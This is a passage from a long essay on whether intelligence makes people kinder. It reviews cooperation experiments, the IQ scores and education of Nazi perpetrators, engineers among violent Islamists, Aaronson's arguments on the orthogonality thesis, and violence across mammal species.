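You can cooperate strategically, because it benefits you, or benevolently, because you care about what happens to the other player. To compare them, suppose you value each point your partner earns as much as *w* points of your own. In a single round against someone you expect to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to you and defecting is worth 5, so you cooperate if *w* is at least two thirds. Against someone you expect to defect, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so you cooperate if *w* is at least one quarter.

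A person whose *w* is above two thirds will therefore cooperate in a single anonymous round whatever they expect the other player to do, while a person whose *w* is zero will defect. But in a repeated game with a high chance of another round and a partner who retaliates, both people may cooperate every time, making their behavior indistinguishable. Single-round games are therefore a better test of whether people care about the other player, since repeated games mainly show whether they can see that cooperation benefits them and manage to keep it going.

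### College test scores

In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, the economist Garett Jones (2008) collected results from 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Few of the experiments included an intelligence test, so Jones used each college's average score on the SAT, the main American admissions test. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their college's average score.

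These scores are averages for whole colleges, and Jones did not know the scores of the students who played. The brighter students at each college may have cooperated more. Or students of every ability may cooperate more at selective colleges, because they come from richer families, care less about small sums, or expect more of their classmates. The correlation would look the same either way.

Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel later dealt with part of this problem by giving the players themselves an IQ test based on matrices. A pair's average score helped predict whether both players cooperated, and players with high scores were more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round.

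Jones's explanation, in an essay for the website Evonomics, is that people with higher IQs are more patient and better at working out what game they are playing, so they focus more on the long-term rewards of cooperation than on the short-term thrill of exploiting someone. This is the strategic cooperation that the threshold describes, and it does not involve kindness. A patient player gives more weight to future rounds, which has the same effect as a higher *δ*.

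### Players grouped by intelligence

The most informative repeated-game experiment is *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019). The researchers gave University of Warwick students a matrix test and invited them back two days later to play in sessions made up of either high scorers or low scorers. The students didn't know how the researchers had sorted them, and most assumed it was random. They played against anonymous partners. After each round, there was a 0.75 chance that the game would continue, and when it ended they got a new partner. Each session lasted 45 minutes.

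The two groups cooperated at similar rates in the first few games and then diverged. By the end, the high scorers cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the low scorers about 40 per cent.

The payoffs made cooperation easy to sustain. *T* was 50, *R* was 48, *P* was 25 and *S* was 12, so the threshold was only 2/25, or 0.08. Someone who broke off mutual cooperation gained 2 points in that round but risked losing 23 in every later one. The low scorers were nevertheless more likely to defect just after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it.

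Small lapses like this can add up quickly, because the partner usually retaliates. A pair has a 92 per cent chance of getting through four rounds without a lapse if each player lapses in 1 per cent of rounds, but a 66 per cent chance if each lapses in 5 per cent. The high scorers were no more forgiving than the low scorers and may have punished defection slightly more often.

The researchers also tried games without a trade-off between immediate and later gains. In the stag hunt, which they describe in VoxEU's *Why societies cooperate*, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, and neither gains by leaving the other to catch a hare. Both groups soon learned to hunt the stag and kept doing so. Intelligence made a large difference only in games where a player could gain now but earn less later, which suggests that intelligence affects cooperation through foresight and consistency.

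Two other results suggest that the high scorers were no kinder. When asked afterwards why they had cooperated, high and low scorers were about equally likely to agree that it was the right thing to do, or that it made them feel nice. In other sessions, Proto and colleagues grouped students by agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, which includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable students cooperated about 10 per cent more in the first round, before they had learned anything about the other players, but the gap shrank as play went on. Intelligence, by contrast, made a difference only after the players had gained experience.

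The low scorers benefited from playing with high scorers. In separate sessions, they cooperated about 14 per cent less than students in mixed sessions did, and earned around 3.5 fewer points a round. The payoffs of high and low scorers in mixed sessions converged by the end, so the high scorers don't seem to have exploited the others.

### A lower chance of another round

Proto and colleagues then kept the payoffs the same but reduced the chance of another round from 0.75 to 0.5. Cooperation stayed low in both groups and the gap between them disappeared, although cooperation rose in one session of high scorers. The researchers conclude that more intelligent people are not unconditional cooperators.

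This result needs some explanation, because 0.5 is still far above the threshold of 0.08. That threshold assumes that your partner is playing grim trigger, but a real player doesn't know this. Suppose that a share *q* of your possible partners cooperate until someone defects, and the rest always defect. When the chance of another round is 0.5, the average payoffs per round are:

| Your strategy | Partner cooperates until someone defects | Partner always defects |
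|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until someone defects** | 48 | 18.5 |
| **Always defect** | 37.5 | 25 |

At the lower chance of another round, conditional cooperation pays better only if *q* is above 38 per cent. When the chance is 0.75, *q* needs to be above only about 16 per cent. Cooperation was therefore much riskier when another round was less likely.

It did not make cooperation any less valuable to the partner. In any round, cooperating still gave your partner 36 more points if they cooperated and 25 more if they defected, and it lowered your own score by 2 or 13 points, respectively. If you expected half your partners to cooperate and valued their points at a quarter of your own, you would have cooperated even in a single round. Most players in both groups must have valued their partners' points less than that or expected fewer partners to cooperate. This is the clearest sign in the repeated-game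 research that the high scorers had cooperated strategically, although a benevolent person may also refuse to keep giving to someone who takes advantage of them.

Kawamura, Miura and colleagues, in *Behavioral change and cognitive ability in repeated prisoner's dilemma game experiments*, found a similar pattern among non-students. Participants with high cognitive ability cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when they knew the number of rounds, and more when they expected the game to last longer.

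Cooperation also depends on what players know about their partners' intelligence. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when the partners were less able. In one version of another game, where the two players prefer different outcomes but both lose if they fail to coordinate, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome. Intelligence had been associated with high cooperation when players of similar ability met without knowing each other's scores, but it sometimes reduced cooperation once players knew they were cleverer than their partners.

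### Truck drivers who played once

Pinker's best-known example comes from *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (2009). Burks, Carpenter and colleagues had 1,066 trainee truck drivers at an American company play an anonymous, single-round game. Two players had $5 each. The first could send all $5 or nothing to the second, who could then send back anything from nothing to $5. The experimenters doubled whatever either player sent. If both sent everything, they ended up with $10 each instead of $5. If only the first player did, the second left with $15 and the first with nothing.

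Each trainee chose what to do in both roles, and drivers with higher IQs were more likely to send the $5 as first mover. The chance was 28 percentage points higher at the highest score than at the lowest. But sending money was also profitable on average, because second movers returned an average of $3.73, which the experimenters doubled to $7.46. Drivers with higher IQs predicted other people's behaviour more accurately and were more willing to take a reasonable risk. After Burks and colleagues allowed for attitudes to risk and expected repayments, the difference fell to 21 points and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

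The second mover's choice is a better test of motive, because someone who cares only about money would return nothing. Among drivers who had received $5, those with higher IQs returned slightly more (a correlation of 0.09). When the first mover had sent nothing, drivers with higher IQs gave less (−0.17). Both correlations are small. IQ accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the first case and about 3 per cent in the second.

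These results fit reciprocity better than benevolence. Each dollar that the second mover sent was worth two to the first mover, whatever the first mover had done. Someone who simply valued the other person's gain would have been willing to send some money either way, though they might have sent more to a partner who had nothing left. The more intelligent drivers distinguished more sharply between people who had trusted them and people who hadn't, which Burks and colleagues describe as greater sensitivity to kind and unkind actions.

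Returning a stranger's money when nobody can punish you for keeping it is not selfish, though. Cleverer people may have a slightly stronger sense of fairness, or they may have learned to reciprocate because it usually benefits them in ordinary life, and done the same in a game where it didn't. This experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it is better evidence of decent motives than anything in the repeated games.

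### Students who defected more

*Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Kanazawa and Fontaine, 2013) reports the opposite result among 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics. The players sat in separate rooms and never met. They played once, for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and then took an intelligence test. Of those who scored at or below the median, 53 per cent cooperated, compared with 37 per cent of those above it. The odds of cooperating fell by about 4 per cent with each extra IQ point, or by roughly half over 15 points.

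Some players chose in front of a blank screen, and others in front of a video of a man playing the same game who sometimes looked into the camera. The video raised cooperation from 35 to 56 per cent, although it gave the players no new reason to cooperate. Kanazawa and Fontaine think that human brains evolved among people who nearly always met face to face and could remember a betrayal. On this view, clever players defect more because they understand better that this game is anonymous and happens only once.

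This evidence is thin. In one half, 20 of 38 participants cooperated, compared with 11 of 30 in the other, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The significant result comes from an analysis of exact scores, and IQ made no significant difference within the upper half. The video's effect looked much stronger among the lower scorers, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

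If the result is real, it counts against the idea that cleverer people care enough about strangers to give up money for them. But it doesn't show that they care less about others than other people do, because self-interest could explain both cooperation and defection. A player who misunderstands the game may cooperate in the hope of being repaid, and one who understands it may defect for money.

*Intelligence promotes cooperation in long-term interaction*, a study of games in which groups contribute to a shared fund, cites several experiments where more intelligent people's choices in single-round games were closer to what game theory predicts. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the theory predicts that players will defect.

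Kanazawa and Fontaine also describe two studies that complicate their account. In a 2007 experiment by Kobe Millet and Siegfried Dewitte, people who gave more than their share to a common fund were more intelligent than people who gave exactly their share or less. Millet and Dewitte suggest that generosity is a way for intelligent people to show that they can spare what they give. In 2012, Han and colleagues found that more intelligent Chinese children were no more generous than their classmates in three standard games, but were more generous in a version of one game in which the players swapped roles, so that a child who made an offer would soon receive one.

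### People who always keep the money

*In Search of Homo economicus* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2014) looked for people who behave like the selfish, rational person in economics textbooks. The researchers had 446 adults from fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs play several games, including the dictator game, in which you divide money between yourself and a stranger who can't object. Giving brings you nothing, so the game is one of the cleanest tests of concern for others.

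Thirty-one people, or about 7 per cent, kept everything in every round. They had high IQs and made decisions deliberately. Another 39 were nearly as selfish but seemed to act on impulse. Yamagishi and colleagues, quoted by PsyPost, say that the first group was less impulsive than even the people who consistently cooperated. The first group combined patience and self-control, two of the main explanations for the link between intelligence and lower crime, with complete indifference to a stranger's payoff.

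A blog post in Discover magazine argues that Yamagishi and colleagues made too much of this group, whom they described as prototypical members of the social and economic elite. The group's average IQ was only 107, about 10 points higher than everyone else's, and the scores overlapped heavily. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15, centred on 107 and 97. You would then expect about 6 per cent of people with an IQ of 97 to be consistently selfish, and about 21 per cent of people with an IQ of 130, so most very intelligent people would still share at least some of the money.

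Those figures come from only 31 people, and keeping the money in a laboratory game may be a poor guide to how they treat their friends. But the study shows that high intelligence, self-control and indifference to strangers can occur together in an ordinary suburb, among people who had committed no crime that the researchers knew of. In a study of conviction records, such people would count as evidence that intelligence makes people behave well.

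### Fast and slow decisions

In a 2012 paper, *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported evidence that people are generous by instinct and selfish on reflection. If so, a cleverer and more reflective population might become less generous. In a typical experiment, four strangers had 40 cents each and could put any amount into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. Players therefore got back only half of each cent they contributed. People who decided quickly gave more. People told to decide within ten seconds also gave more than people told to wait at least that long.

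Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of these experiments for a joint report in 2017 and found no effect. On average, people under time pressure gave 0.4 percentage points less than people who had to wait, whereas in the original data they had given 8.6 points more. The difference probably came from how the researchers treated people who broke the time limit. In the replication, about two thirds of those told to hurry took longer than ten seconds. When the laboratories excluded such people, as Rand and colleagues had done, the fast group gave about 10 points more.

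Leaving out participants who break their group's time rule spoils the random assignment. If people confused by the instructions tend to respond slowly and give little, dropping slow responders from the hurried group removes many of its low givers. Few people in the other group break their rule, so most of its low givers stay in. The hurried group will then look more generous even if hurrying has no effect on anyone.

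In 2016, Rand published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 67 experiments in which researchers pushed people toward intuition or deliberation. Intuition increased cooperation by about 17 per cent when cooperating could not benefit the player, and had no significant effect when it could. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis of 82 experiments and found a much weaker effect. No effect was detectable once they excluded six experiments in which researchers had told people to rely on their emotions. Such instructions may suggest to participants that the researcher wants them to be generous.

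So there is little reason to think that reflection itself makes people selfish. But these experiments changed how people made decisions, not how intelligent they were, and a very intelligent person can decide quickly. The results weaken one argument that intelligence reduces kindness, but do not show that intelligence increases it.

### What people say about trust and giving

Surveys reach far more people than laboratory games, and their results are more favourable to intelligent people. Noah Carl and Francesco Billari reported in 2014 that Americans who did better on a short vocabulary test were more likely to say that most people can be trusted. But trust is a belief about how other people will behave, and someone can hold it without wishing them well. Intelligent people may also be more trusting because their neighbours and colleagues are more trustworthy.

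Armin Falk and colleagues asked more directly about altruism in the Global Preferences Survey, published in 2018, which covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries. They asked people how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much of a windfall they would donate. People who rated themselves as better at mathematics described themselves as more altruistic, more trusting, and more willing to return favours and to punish unfair treatment.

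This is some of the broadest evidence that cognitive ability goes with concern for others, but it relies on participants' own reports of their mathematical ability and of how much of an imaginary windfall they would donate. People who want to look good may claim to be both clever and generous. People with more education and money may also find it easier to imagine giving a windfall away, whatever their IQ. In the dictator game, where the money is real, the most consistently selfish people in Yamagishi's sample scored above average in intelligence.

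## Highly educated organisers of mass killing

The consistently selfish people in Yamagishi's sample did nothing worse than keep a stranger's money. Critics of the argument from human evidence usually point to much worse people, such as the educated men who planned and ran the Nazi genocide.

### The intelligence tests at Nuremberg

In late 1945, the American army psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave a widely used intelligence test, the Wechsler-Bellevue, to 21 leading Nazis awaiting trial at Nuremberg. The test classed scores of 80 to 119 as normal and 128 or more as "very superior", a level that about 2.2 per cent of people reached, according to The Vintage News (2016). The defendants averaged 128. Their individual scores, listed on the website Famous Trials, ranged from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, a former economics minister.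 Twelve scored 128 or more, whereas you would expect fewer than one to do so in a random group of 21.

The scores may be somewhat too high. Gilbert used a German adaptation of an American test, with American norms. The test also compares people with others of their own age, so Schacht, who was 68, needed fewer correct answers than a young man for the same score. *Anatomy of Malice*, Dimsdale's (2013) lecture about the Nuremberg tests, describes Gilbert as a social psychologist with little clinical experience. Zillmer, a neuropsychologist who later analysed the prison records, told Najafi in the interview *Bats and Dancing Bears* that the defendants competed with each other and asked to try again when they got something wrong. But even if you take ten points off every score, the defendants' average is still higher than the scores of almost nine in ten people.

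Within the group, men with higher scores received milder verdicts on average. The three men the court acquitted averaged 136, the seven it sent to prison averaged 128, and the eleven it sentenced to death averaged 126. With so few men, this could easily be chance, and Seyss-Inquart was hanged despite scoring 141. Still, these scores could be used to argue that intelligence restrains people as easily as to argue the opposite.

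Gilbert and the prison psychiatrist, Douglas Kelley, agreed that the defendants were sane as a group, but Gilbert thought they were narcissistic psychopaths, while Kelley thought you could find men like Göring behind big desks anywhere. If Gilbert was right, we can learn little from the scores about how intelligence affects people with a normal conscience. Kelley's view implies that high intelligence failed to restrain fairly ordinary people. Zillmer's analysis of the defendants' inkblot tests is closer to Kelley's view. He found no personality that the leaders shared and no particular inclination to violence, though inkblot tests are weak evidence.

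### Doctorates among planners and commanders

On 20 January 1942, fifteen officials met in a villa at Wannsee, on the edge of Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates, mostly in law. Some used their training at the meeting, where the officials spent much of their time discussing how to classify people with one or two Jewish grandparents. Wilhelm Stuckart, a doctor of law who had helped write the Nazi race laws, complained that the proposed rules would create endless administrative work and suggested compulsory sterilisation instead.

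The Einsatzgruppen also had well-educated commanders. These mobile units followed the German army into the Soviet Union in 1941 and shot Jews and others behind the front. Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates, led the unit whose men shot more than 33,000 Jews in two days at Babyn Yar, outside Kyiv. Walter Stahlecker, who led another unit, had a doctorate in law, as did many of his senior officers. Otto Ohlendorf, who had studied law and economics, told the Nuremberg court that his unit had killed about 90,000 people in a year. But Karl Jäger, who had no degree and used to build mechanical musical instruments, commanded a smaller unit under Stahlecker and reported 137,346 killings in five months.

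These doctorates are shocking but less informative than they look, because senior German civil servants normally needed a law degree, and many went on to take a doctorate, which took less time than a modern one. A meeting of the same ministries on a routine matter would also have included many people with doctorates. The SS security service, which supplied many of the Einsatzgruppen commanders, also deliberately recruited young graduates.

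### Why leaders' scores prove little

Hall, Pinker and others claim only that intelligence tends to make people benevolent. That can be true however many brilliant murderers there are, as long as murderers are rarer among intelligent people than among everyone else. A single brilliant murderer would refute only the stronger claim that intelligence always makes people benevolent, which hardly anyone believes.

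The Nuremberg scores can't show whether they are rarer, because organisations choose their leaders partly for ability. Suppose that whatever gets people to the top of a movement has a correlation *r* with IQ, and that the movement's members have an average IQ of *m* and the usual standard deviation of 15. The leaders' average is then

*m* + 15 × *r* × *i*,

where *i* is the number of standard deviations by which the people who reach the top exceed the average member in whatever gets them there. If one member in 10,000 reaches the top, *i* is about 3.96. With an *r* of 0.5 and average members, the leaders would have an average IQ of about 130. If intelligence put people off the movement, so that its members averaged only 95, its leaders would still average about 125. You would get the same numbers for a navy or a large charity. An average of 128 at Nuremberg is therefore about what you would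 expect whether intelligence drew people towards Nazism or away from it.

To test whether educated people were more or less likely to take part, you need to compare the share of educated people who did with the share of uneducated people who did. Nobody has a complete list of perpetrators with their schooling, but figures exist for people who joined Nazi organisations. The historian Michael Kater estimated that about 45 per cent of German doctors joined the Nazi party, compared with roughly a quarter of adult men. About 7 per cent of doctors joined the SS, many times the rate in the general population. Students were also early supporters, and Nazi candidates won control of the national student federation in 1931, two years before Hitler took power.

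The figures do not suggest that a university education protected Germans against Nazism. However, they measure party membership rather than participation in killing, and doctors had professional reasons to join, since the regime was expelling Jewish doctors and filling their posts.

### Engineers among violent Islamists

The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog have collected better data on violent Islamists. In the research behind their book *Engineers of jihad*, they listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world and found education information for 284. Of these, 196 (69 per cent) had gone to university. In the Arab world in the 1980s, when many of them were students, only about 12 per cent of young people went to university. Even if all 120 people with missing information had never gone, the share would be 48.5 per cent, and people with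 a university education would be nearly seven times as likely as others to be on the list.

That ratio is probably too high, because journalists and courts write more about leaders than about ordinary fighters, who may not appear on any list. In Western countries, by contrast, education apparently went with less violence. Of 265 Islamist extremists who had plotted or carried out attacks there, Gambetta and Hertog could find only 33 who had been to university, or 12.5 per cent, far below the normal share in those countries.

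Engineers were heavily overrepresented among the militants in the Muslim world. Gambetta and Hertog knew what 178 of these militants had studied, and 78 of those, or 44 per cent, were engineers. Only about 18 per cent of male students in the same countries studied engineering, so the odds of being an engineer were about three and a half times as high among the militants. *Why do so many jihadis have engineering degrees?*, an article in Maclean's, says that engineers were 14 times as common as chance would predict, probably because this figure compares them with the whole population instead of with other graduates. Even so, The Independent describes a Muslim engineer's chance of becoming a violent Islamist as "minuscule", though two to four times that of other graduates.

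Gambetta and Hertog reject the explanation that terrorist groups recruit engineers to build bombs, because a few specialists usually make the bombs and many of the engineers in Hamas held management jobs. They also doubt that engineers recruiting their friends explains the pattern, since it appears in groups that developed independently.

They propose two causes that work together. One is frustrated ambition. Engineering degrees were prestigious and attracted talented students, but from the 1970s onwards Middle Eastern economies failed to provide the careers those students expected. Saudi Arabia was an exception. Engineers could easily find work there, and of the nine Saudi militants whose subject was known, only one was an engineer. The other cause is a mindset that combines a dislike of ambiguity with a desire for an orderly society. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 per cent of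 male engineers were both religious and conservative, the highest share in any field. Engineers were also nearly absent from left-wing terrorist groups outside the Muslim world, but students of law and the humanities were common in those groups.

The evidence for the mindset is indirect, because the militants were never given personality tests. Crace (2017), in a review of *Engineers of Jihad*, complains that the book relies too much on one correlation and neglects the militants' beliefs about paradise and other religious matters. But intelligence is a poor explanation for the excess of engineers. Medicine and science also required high exam marks, yet only 23 of the militants had studied them, and the larger number of engineering students explains only part of that gap. People of similar ability behaved differently, depending on their goals and experiences.

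### Aaronson's defence of enlightenment

Scott Aaronson considers the educated Nazis in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) and still thinks that knowledge tends to improve people. He rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, that you can infer more or less nothing about a mind's goals from its intelligence. If you accept this, he writes, "you can't regard education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". You would have to say that knowledge is good only for those who already share your values, and that everyone else should stay ignorant. Aaronson thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. In his view, it has widened their sympathies and helped to end slavery and emancipate women.

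Aaronson admits that a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 could care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals so completely. Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, so instead of the orthogonality thesis, he says he believes at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". If you treat a correlation as the cosine of an angle, the Swedish correlation of about 0.18 between intelligence and avoiding violent convictions gives an angle of about 80 degrees, which is large but less than a right angle.

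Aaronson says that the professors among the Nazis were mostly second-raters who resented better colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. The Allies had Bohr, Fermi, Turing, von Neumann and many others. He describes the Second World War as a civilization-scale test of the orthogonality thesis, in which the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted more intelligent people.

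The history doesn't fit this claim well. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and they supported Hitler in 1924, long before it could help their careers. Aaronson also says that Martin Heidegger is the kind of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi. But Heidegger was one of the most influential philosophers of the twentieth century, and denying that he was first-rate because he wrote unclearly makes it too easy to dismiss inconvenient cases.

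Many of the scientists on Aaronson's list were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so the Nazis made enemies of them regardless of their moral views. Germany lost them because it persecuted Jews, and that would have happened even if intelligence had no effect on morality. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which killed millions of its own people and did most of the fighting against the German army.

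Aaronson's claim that you must choose between the practical thesis and a belief in education has a more basic problem. A comment on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a LessWrong essay that quotes him, points out that knowledge helps you achieve your goals, and most humans already have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of people around them. Parents who learn that lead paint harms children will strip it from the nursery because they already love their children, while a landlord who cares only about rent can learn the same fact and do nothing. Descriptions of slave ships turned many British readers against the slave trade, but only because those readers could already feel pity. You can therefore consistently think that education improves most people and that it would not improve a mind that started with no moral goals.

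Aaronson could reply that education sometimes gives people new goals instead of just helping them pursue old ones. That is true, but the result then depends on what they are taught. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported in 2015 that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still far more antisemitic in surveys from 1996 and 2006 than Germans born earlier or later. The share with extreme views was two to three times that of the population as a whole. Nazi propaganda also used radio, films and the Hitler Youth, but these people had spent years being taught to hate at school. Aaronson would call this miseducation, and he would be right, but telling miseducation from education requires judging the values being taught.

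Aaronson's argument does succeed against the view that learning never changes what people care about. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he says he failed to see as far ahead as they did and should update his views. He also announces a debate with Soares about orthogonality, which suggests he still considered the question open.

### Ability multiplies the harm

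Aaronson concedes that the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan had never learned how to build nuclear weapons. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist with a European doctorate, and his education greatly increased the damage he could do. His network later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

A group's average harm per person is *p* × *h*, where *p* is the share of people who set out to do serious harm and *h* is the average amount each of them does. If greater ability lowers *p* and raises *h*, the total can go either way. On the Swedish curve, men in the lowest band of scores were about 21 times as likely to have a conviction for violence as men in the highest. If that ratio also held for more serious crimes, violent men in the highest band would have to do 21 times as much harm each to cancel out the difference. That is implausible for pub fights, where intelligence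 doesn't increase the damage a man does, but quite possible for someone who runs a government department.

Adolf Eichmann's work in Hungary shows how much damage administrative skill can do. He had left school without qualifications, but by 1944 he had spent six years organising the removal of Jews from one country after another. He arrived in Budapest that March with fewer than 200 staff. He and Hungarian officials divided the country into zones and removed the Jews from each in turn, holding them near railway lines until trains were ready. Between 15 May and 9 July they deported about 437,000 people, nearly 8,000 a day, most of them to Auschwitz, where the SS murdered the majority on arrival. That is more than 2,000 victims for every member of his staff, although the Hungarian police rounded up most of them.

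In a crime rate, Eichmann would count as one offender among millions, which is the weakness Peter and Schneier saw in arguments from averages. Estimating the worst that could happen also requires knowing how much power the most dangerous people can get and who can stop them. In July 1944, after protests from abroad and with Germany losing the war, the Hungarian regent Miklós Horthy ordered the deportations to stop. Eichmann was as skilled and determined as before, but he could not continue without the Hungarian police, and most of the roughly 200,000 Jews still in Budapest escaped deportation that summer.

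## Violence across species and human treatment of animals

Studies of crime and cooperation compare people with one another. Goertzel later compares species instead, arguing that more intelligent animals tend to be more compassionate. One can check this by comparing how often different animals kill their own kind, and by looking at how humans, the most intelligent species, treat other animals.

### Killing within a species

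In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) collected records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. They calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species, counting every kind of killing, including infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups. They found such killing in almost 40 per cent of the species. After adjusting for how closely the species are related, they estimated that it causes 0.3 per cent of mammal deaths on average.

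Gómez and colleagues' figure of 2 per cent for humans is a prediction based on related species, not a count of human deaths. They converted each species' share of violent deaths, *p*, into ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), averaged these values with more weight on closer relatives, and converted the average back into a percentage. If humans had only two related species, equally close, with shares of 1 and 4 per cent, the prediction would be about 2 per cent.

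This method works only if related species are similar. The usual measure of similarity, *λ*, is 0 if relatives are no more alike than any two mammals, and 1 if they are as alike as you would expect from a trait that drifts at random as species split. Here *λ* was above 0.6 but clearly below 1, so ancestry matters a lot but is not the only influence. Killing was also more common in social species than in solitary ones, and in territorial species than in others. Humans are both social and territorial, but allowing for this raised the prediction only from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent. Most of the predicted share comes from our being primates, whose common ancestor had an estimated share of 2.3 per cent.

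In the commentary *Lethal violence deep in the human lineage*, the evolutionary biologist Pagel (2016) notes that the predicted share, 2 per cent, is about six times the average for mammals. He adds that the share in human records later rose and fell too quickly for genetic change to explain. The 458,000 homicides of 2021 were about 0.7 per cent of the world's deaths that year, a third of the predicted share but twice the mammal average. Pagel describes a two-hundredfold fall, but he compares a share of all deaths with a yearly murder rate.

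Gómez and colleagues did not test whether intelligence affects violence. Their results don't suggest that it makes mammals gentler, because primates are among the more violent groups. Whales, which also have large brains, seldom kill each other, but rabbits seldom do either. In Pacific Standard's *The Nature of Human Violence*, Gómez said his team had found high levels of violence in rhinos, ground squirrels, marmots and horses.

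Combining every kind of killing may hide important differences. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) criticizes Gómez and colleagues for this and looks separately at five kinds of aggression in 100 primate species. Infanticide occurred in 65 per cent of them, and about a fifth killed adults of their own or another group. Species with more everyday squabbling were no more likely to kill. Majolo and colleagues point out that killing an adult safely takes cooperation and planning, so intelligence may make it easier. However, they recorded only whether anyone had ever seen a species kill, so species that researchers have watched for decades are more likely to be counted as killing.

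Cowl and Shultz tested the role of intelligence more directly in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*. They compared brain size with the rate of conflict between females in 45 wild populations of 23 species. They expected larger brains to go with less conflict, but found more. Brain size made no difference to the rate of conflict between any one pair of females, so the likely reason is that large-brained primates live in large groups, where each female has more rivals. The measure of conflict covers much more than violence, including threats and giving way to a rival, but the results give no sign that larger brains make primates more peaceful.

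### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest living relatives and are equally close to humans. In 2010, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave them a long series of mental tests. Chimpanzees did better with tools and physical causes, bonobos did better at understanding others, and neither was clearly more intelligent overall.

Chimpanzees and bonobos differ greatly in how often they kill. In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues combined five decades of field records and counted 152 killings, some only suspected, in 18 chimpanzee communities, and one suspected killing in four bonobo communities. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports that one community in Gabon killed about 0.8 outsiders a year and that the Ngogo community in Uganda killed 1.38. Chimpanzees usually kill more where there are more males and less space, but *Parochial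 cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that killings in the Taï forest stayed rare even when the population was denser. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, published in 2026, reports a deadly clash between groups, though it still describes intense aggression as rarer in bonobos than in chimpanzees.

Brian Hare, Victoria Wobber and Richard Wrangham proposed in 2012 that bonobos became less aggressive through a process they call self-domestication. Bonobos live south of the Congo River, where food is more evenly spread and no gorillas compete for it. Females could therefore stay together, support each other against aggressive males and choose gentler mates. Over many generations, gentler males would have left more offspring.

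Hare and Wrangham compare this with an experiment that Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. Belyaev bred foxes purely for tameness, and within decades they sought out human company. Hare later found that their cubs were better than ordinary foxes at following a pointing finger, although nobody had bred them for cleverness. If bonobos changed in the same way, selection first made them more tolerant, and tolerance then let them use their intelligence to cooperate. This order differs from Hall's view that greater intelligence produces better behaviour.

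*Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) disputes the theory, concluding that evolution has not reduced aggression in bonobos. The researchers recorded 3,243 aggressive acts among 189 apes in 22 zoo groups and found that chimpanzees and bonobos were about equally aggressive overall. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than female chimpanzees, while female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did.

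But zoo groups never meet strangers, and most chimpanzee killings in the wild are attacks on neighbours. Majolo and colleagues found that everyday aggression is a poor guide to killing, so bonobos could quarrel as much as chimpanzees and still kill less. Bonobos may keep the peace partly by force, with males behaving well because females would punish them if they didn't. In *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, males were the victims in 85 per cent of cases where females attacked together, and some of these attacks cause severe injuries.

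Wrangham extends the theory to humans in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). He distinguishes reactive aggression, which is hot-tempered, from proactive aggression, which is planned, and argues that humans have little of the first and a lot of the second. He thinks that language let our ancestors conspire to execute violent bullies, and that thousands of generations of these executions bred a calmer species. On this theory, intelligence made people gentler by making them better at organized killing, and they are still good at it.

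### Farmed animals

Chimpanzees sometimes attack other apes. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two occasions on which a large party of chimpanzees attacked a smaller group of gorillas and killed an infant. Humans kill other animals on a much larger scale.

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, or about ten for every person alive, according to figures from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization. Around nine in ten are chickens. The number of chickens killed each year rose from about 6.6 billion in 1961 to about 75 billion in the early 2020s, and the number killed per person rose from about two to more than nine.

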